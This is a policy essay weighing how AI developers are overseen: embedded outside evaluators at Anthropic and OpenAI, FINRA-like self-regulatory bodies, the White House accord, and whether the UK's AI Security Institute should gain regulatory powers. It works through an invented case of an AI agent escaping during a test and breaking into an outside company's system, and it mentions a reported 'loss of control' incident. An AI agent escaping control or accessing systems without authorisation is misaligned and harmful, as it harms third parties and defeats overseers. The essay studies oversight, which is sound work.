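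The two proposals differ most in what happens before anyone trusts the tests. Under Hassabis's plan, a company could ignore the body during that period. Amodei's agency could stop a dangerous model immediately, but it could also stop a harmless one because of a bad test.

#### Splitting the body into three

In their reply to Hassabis, Nguyen and colleagues proposed splitting the work into three separately funded parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would fund shared testing tools so that results from different evaluators could be compared. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, could be paired with a civil liberties group.

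They would also put companies' funding and the evaluators' access in the same multi-year contract, so that a developer that disliked a report could not quietly cut off access while still advertising its support for the evaluators. Results would come in three versions: a public rating, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

This would stop a developer from paying for the standard that judges it. But the plan deals mainly with who measures a model and leaves open who could keep one off the market. It also depends on companies running shared tools well. The SEC recently proposed taking direct control of a shared system that exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies run to track market trades. Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) cites persistent concerns about its cost overruns, funding and governance.

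FINRA's board illustrates the danger of industry influence. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor after finding that it had failed to enforce its rules against dealers who had too much influence over it. The settlement led to boards without an industry majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a blog post, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. If the SEC agrees, the model that Hassabis borrowed will lose one of its main protections against capture.

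Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing agency couldn't understand every risk and would attract political pressure. He wants government agencies to test for national security risks and several private organisations to check whether developers' claims about their safeguards are true. A developer that could choose among the private organisations might pick the most lenient one, as European carmakers could with approval authorities, so somebody would have to supervise these organisations.

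#### What became of the White House plan

Days after Hassabis published his proposal, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. Under this plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and the AI industry and Wall Street would help set its standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

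Developers had a reason to want such a standing regulator, which would at least have set rules in advance. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a third model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

The administration later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The president signed a voluntary accord with the companies in September, but it created no regulator.

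### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did the same. Neither pledge gave the evaluators any power over model releases. The two companies then offered quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the hidden text.

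Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, but has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has said that embedded evaluators should not have this kind of commercial tie.

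In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

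Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries an NPR report, says that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. This restriction matters because engineers often know where a company's problems are. An AI safety researcher also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

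Employees may hesitate to talk anyway. OpenAI fired three people in October, and two of them believed it was because of their contact with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed one fired employee's account of the atmosphere inside the company. Whichever account is right, the firings give an engineer who knows about an escaped agent a reason to be careful about discussing it.

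Goodfire's researchers will study the insides of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's staff debug them, so its role differs from an audit. It will still publish some of what it learns. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation has only six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Publication caused conflict from the start. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this was not accurate for all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. OpenAI also asks, in its published principles, for time to fix problems before assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should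 test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay protects users while a fault remains unfixed, but it could last beyond the model's release.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access, such as desks and laptops, better than its powers. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their access, and the examiners can start a process that leads to an order. Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish what it finds.

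A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people could not audit a whole AI company. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. METR could respond by examining a few safety claims thoroughly, but readers would need to know which claims it had not examined.

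### The White House accord and California's auditors

The White House accord of 29 September asks six companies to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method.

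The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The public has no right to see the audit. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, but it would first have to learn that the claim was false.

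California's SB 813 adds some public control over private auditors, though developers may still pay them and the state gains no new power to stop a model. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would similarly require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct.

Enforcers can act without waiting for these auditors. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An independent audit could make such a case easier to prove, which might make developers more cautious about what they show auditors.

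### The escaped agent under six arrangements

In the invented case, a developer discovers two weeks before release that its agent entered an outside company's system during a test. Government testers or private evaluators have started work, and the developer hasn't decided whether to volunteer what it knows. For designs that don't yet exist in AI, the table assumes a law along the lines described above.

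| Arrangement | Who learns what, and when | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | The authority learns of the escape if the developer admits it or has to hand over the logs. Its investigators can know the same day. | The same authority, if the legal conditions for an urgent order are met |
| Full separation | The institute learns of the escape only if the developer volunteers it. It may discover in its own tests that the agent tends to escape. The regulator hears from neither. | A regulator with the right powers, but it has no finding to act on |
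| Two bodies with a referral rule | The institute learns the same as under full separation. The regulator hears within 24 hours if the agent is still active, or later if the developer misses a deadline for repairs. | The regulator |
| Tester with a right of access | The institute can find the escape in the logs, probably within days if it knows what to ask for. | The developer alone, unless the institute may alert a regulator |
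| Resident examiners | Examiners may see the incident report about when the company's managers do. The public doesn't. | The authority that employs the examiners |
| Private testers under a public authority | An evaluator with wide access may find the escape during its contract. The authority learns of it only if the rules require a report. | Under the accord, the company and its board. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body, by failing the model |

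None of these arrangements automatically warns the company whose system the agent entered. Confidentiality could delay the warning, because testers who promise to keep a developer's secrets may not be free to tell the victim. A law that protected the developer's report would need an explicit exception for warning victims, like the one for serious safety risks in English healthcare.

A right of access and a referral rule would each make up for much of what the other lacks. If the institute demanded the logs on the first day and got them on the fourth, it might identify the break-in by the sixth and notify the regulator by the seventh. That would leave a week to decide whether to delay the release. Resident examiners might save several of those days, but Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had months and still didn't get the bank to act in time.

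## Whether institutes should become regulators

People who want AISI or CAISI to become a regulator may have any of four changes in mind, and each would need a different law:

1. Put the institute on a statutory footing. A law creates it and states its purpose, so ministers can't close or redirect it by themselves.
2. Give it a right of access. Developers have to let it test their models and read their logs, and a court can penalise those that refuse.
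3. Give it the power to stop a release. It can order a developer to delay or withdraw a model.
4. Create a new regulator that draws on it. The institute goes on testing and advising, and another body issues the orders.

An argument for one of these changes often doesn't support the others. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without AISI is a reason to give AISI a right of access, but AISI could have that right without any power over releases. If a developer ignored a serious warning, that would be a reason to let some public body stop the release, but it wouldn't settle whether that body should be AISI.

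### What each change would do

A statutory footing mainly protects an institute from its own government. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent department in his first week as prime minister. James Ball reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that several AI policy functions were to go to a new department around the prime minister. AISI seems to have benefited, since it now briefs Burnham directly, but a prime minister who disliked its findings could sideline it just as easily. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls the American institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its third name in three years.

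That protection could also slow an institute's response if a new kind of risk appeared suddenly. In February 2025 ministers renamed AISI and narrowed its focus to security without asking Parliament. If an Act had fixed its purpose in detail, they might have needed another Act to change it.

Even with a right of access, AISI would have to persuade someone else to act. The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill goes part of the way towards such a right.

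An authority can block releases through stop orders, which let a developer release a model unless the authority intervenes, or through licensing, which requires the authority's approval before release. A shortage of testers delays every developer under licensing, whereas under stop orders it lets some models through untested.

Suppose developers release 50 models a year that need a licence, and each test takes five people four weeks. That adds up to 1,000 weeks of work, or about 22 full-time testers if each works 45 weeks a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could manage that. But Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out in *AI & Human Rights* that developers keep updating AI products after release. If 200 updates a year each needed a new licence, the work would take about 89 testers and leave AISI with few people for research.

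### British proposals before the summer of 2026

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national laboratory in June 2023, before AISI existed. The laboratory would research and test AI safety and supply the expertise for a future regulator. The government set up the laboratory but not the regulator.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, to give it more independence from ministers. He proposed giving AISI a statutory footing and something close to a right of access, but not the power to stop releases.

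The bill never came. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no movement on it under Burnham, and frustration among members of the House of Lords. One of them, Lord Holmes, introduced his own bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for AISI to have statutory powers and to work more closely with sectoral regulators. It argues that the safety of a general-purpose model depends on where people use it. A laboratory test may reveal little about how a model will behave in a hospital, and the medicines regulator knows more about hospitals than AISI does.

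ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes making AISI a licensing regulator. Licensing makes more sense if one bad release could be catastrophic, because waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late. If most mistakes are reversible, it's harder to justify delaying every model to catch a few bad ones.

In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator sets broad goals, such as keeping the risk of misuse low, and lets companies choose how to meet them. This suits a field in which a detailed test can be out of date within a year. But a company can argue that it met a broad goal in its own way, so a breach is harder to prove than if the rules had set a number.

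### Two parliamentary committees, two regulators

In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees called for a new regulator, but they had different bodies in mind. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee had studied harms such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, adds that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block a release.

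Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, wants a single regulator that would "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. Ludlam and colleagues say the regulator could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The same body would then test systems and enforce the rules, as the EU's AI Office does.

Ludlam and colleagues object that a single regulator could lack specialist knowledge of how different industries use AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". The Office has an interest in keeping its role, but it has got developers to change their practices under existing law. A regulator for unfair profiling would need to understand how prisons and employers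 use software, and AISI's simulated network attacks would help little with that.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, looked at the most capable models instead. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, attributes AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. But voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

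SCL, a British association for technology law, describes the committee's plan for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a regulator distinct from AISI would enforce the limits. The regulator could:

- require independent checks of developers' safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
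- delay or prohibit a release;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

This plan would work fairly well in the invented case. The developer would have to report that its agent had escaped, and the regulator could halt both the model's release and the tests in which the escape happened. If the developer later changed the model's safeguards substantially, it would have to get the model reassessed.

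The committees also differ on who should decide how much risk is too much. Byrne's committee would give that decision to ministers because they answer to Parliament. But ministers want investment, and they negotiate with an American government that has already held up AISI's access to new models. Sobel's regulator would set policy itself, which might protect it from some of that pressure but would give voters less say.

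Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of seriously damaging the UK's security, and would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". Somebody would have to judge whether an unfinished system met that definition, and AISI's testers are the obvious candidates. According to Mondaq, the bill is unlikely to get far without government support.

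### The government's position in late 2026

Ministers have not adopted either committee's plan. Ludlam and colleagues say the reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to Byrne's committee would be due in mid-January 2027.

Burnham's statements so far point towards international agreement rather than a British regulator. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. One aim is to let independent experts check whether developers are managing their risks. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, and 10 Downing Street has offered its expertise to other countries. The announcement mentions no new regulator and no new powers for AISI. But AISI would become a little more like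 a regulator if it later tested models against standards it had written.

The Cabinet Office has also rejected calls for a "last resort" authority that could switch off autonomous models in an emergency. A spokesperson argued that blocking access in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing the models elsewhere, according to Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

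National orders have limited reach, but this is a better argument against relying on the power to issue them than against having it. A British order couldn't stop an agent running on American servers, but it could remove a faulty model from British hospitals and power companies that had come to depend on it. It could also bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its American parent company could move the work abroad.

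### Australia's plan for a new regulator

Australia's government has gone further than Britain's. On 10 November 2026 it announced that the most advanced AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties.

A parliamentary committee then recommended more money for the existing Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also proposed barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found. The proposed limit resembles the restriction in the American cyber-reporting law and suggests that a country can create an enforcer while still trying to protect companies'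 candor. The proposals have no legal force yet.

### American bills and what the companies want

In the US, the main bills for compulsory testing would give the job to agencies other than CAISI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of November 2026 would assign testing to the National Security Agency instead.

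Both choices make sense if lawmakers worry mainly about weapons and cyberattacks, because these agencies have staff with security clearances and long experience of secret work. But neither agency is used to explaining its findings to the public, and developers would struggle to contest a test whose details were classified. CAISI could still supply methods and people, but another agency would hold the regulatory power.

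Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

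The companies are asking for more regulation than the president wants. OpenAI has called for national rules that include independent assessments and set out when AI development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. It wants the rules to focus on the biggest AI companies. Amodei already favoured a federal agency that could block releases. In a November essay, he set out principles for legislation that include testing, auditing and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

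TechRadar suspects some self-interest, because rich companies can afford expensive tests more easily than their smaller rivals. OpenAI's wish to spare small firms weakens that suspicion, though a growing competitor would eventually come under the rules too. Requests for regulation like these make it less likely that the largest developers would stop cooperating just because an institute gained legal powers. Still, a company that asks for a regulator may object when that regulator delays its launch.

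### What conversion would cost

The most obvious drawback of making AISI a regulator is the loss of voluntary access. Developers now tell it things that would be hard to list in a law, such as why they chose one training method over another. A company facing a regulator might send only what the law requires, after its lawyers had checked it.

But the voluntary cooperation AISI would be giving up has never been reliable. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused AISI early access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. After the Hugging Face attack, the committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

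AISI could also lose some of its international role if it became a regulator. An opinion column in Mint argues that American companies looking for an independent evaluator should use AISI, because it has no commercial conflicts and some distance from Silicon Valley. Those companies might accept a foreign tester more readily than a foreign regulator. Other governments might also hesitate to borrow testers whose findings could lead to a British order against one of their companies.

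Hiring would probably become slower and more expensive. A regulator needs lawyers and investigators as well as researchers, and if the budget didn't grow, paying them would take money from testing. AISI's researchers might also have to spend months on one contested case while new models came out. Byrne's committee wants AISI to keep its access to talent, which is easier if another body handles enforcement.

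As a regulator, AISI would also have to be more careful about publishing. It can now warn the public about a model's hacking skills without first holding a hearing. If a test result could lead to a ban, AISI's lawyers would probably want the developer to reply before anyone else saw it. A regulator could publish a general warning in the meantime, but it would have to avoid seeming to have already decided the case.

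A developer that lost months of sales because of an AISI order would have good reason to sue, and in court it could demand to see the test methods and question the people who designed them. If AISI lost, developers might take its later warnings less seriously. A separate regulator would take over most of the legal work, but the developer would still challenge AISI's tests, because they would be the evidence for the order.

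Any British regulator, whether or not it grew out of AISI, would have limited power over foreign developers. Byrne's committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the US and China. A company could launch a model elsewhere first, as with Mythos 5.1. If the model were open-weight, a British order after release would achieve very little, because anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

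Australia's parliamentary committee suggested that developers that train models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so that each country wouldn't have to repeat every test. For Britain, this might mean accepting CAISI's results for American models. But the White House could then decide which results to share.

A new regulator would also take time to set up. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first main duties on illegal content didn't take effect until March 2025, even though Ofcom, which enforces them, already existed. Until an AI regulator was ready, Parliament could let ministers delay a model's release on AISI's advice, though that would temporarily bring AISI close to enforcement.

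### Finding a danger and being unable to act

A government has to weigh these costs against the risk that a developer will release a model even after AISI warns it of a serious danger. How much this risk should worry a government depends on how often developers ignore warnings.

Suppose an institute that only advises learns of 90% of dangerous models in time, because developers trust it. A regulator would probably learn of fewer, but it could stop 95% of those. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

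| Share of warnings that developers act on | Dangerous releases the adviser prevents | Dangerous models a regulator must find to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% |

If developers act on nearly every warning, AISI gains nothing by becoming a regulator, and it would prevent fewer dangerous releases if developers became less candid with it. If they act on only half the warnings, AISI as a regulator could miss almost half the dangerous models it now detects and still prevent as many releases. The table leaves out the harmless models that a regulator would stop by mistake, which would weaken the case for making AISI a regulator.

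A separate regulator is meant to add the power to block releases while keeping developers open with AISI. If AISI still learned of 90% of dangerous models and the regulator stopped 95% of those, the two bodies would prevent about 86% of dangerous releases, however often developers ignored AISI's advice. This only works if developers keep talking to AISI once they know its findings can lead to an order.

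The share of warnings that developers act on is not public. Developers told Byrne's committee that they would not release unsafe models, but SCL notes that their safety thresholds differ and that they judge for themselves whether they have met them. OpenAI failed to act on some of its own warnings before the Hugging Face attack, so it might not always have acted on AISI's either.

An average could also be misleading. A company will usually accept advice that takes a few days' work to follow, and is more likely to resist advice that delays an important launch. The most capable models may well be both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so developers might follow 95% of AISI's recommendations and still reject the few that matter most.

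AISI could help settle the question without new powers by publishing how many of its serious recommendations developers rejected before a release each year, with no companies named. A low number would suggest that a right of access might be enough, but even one rejected warning about a very dangerous model would be a strong argument for giving somebody the power to stop its release.
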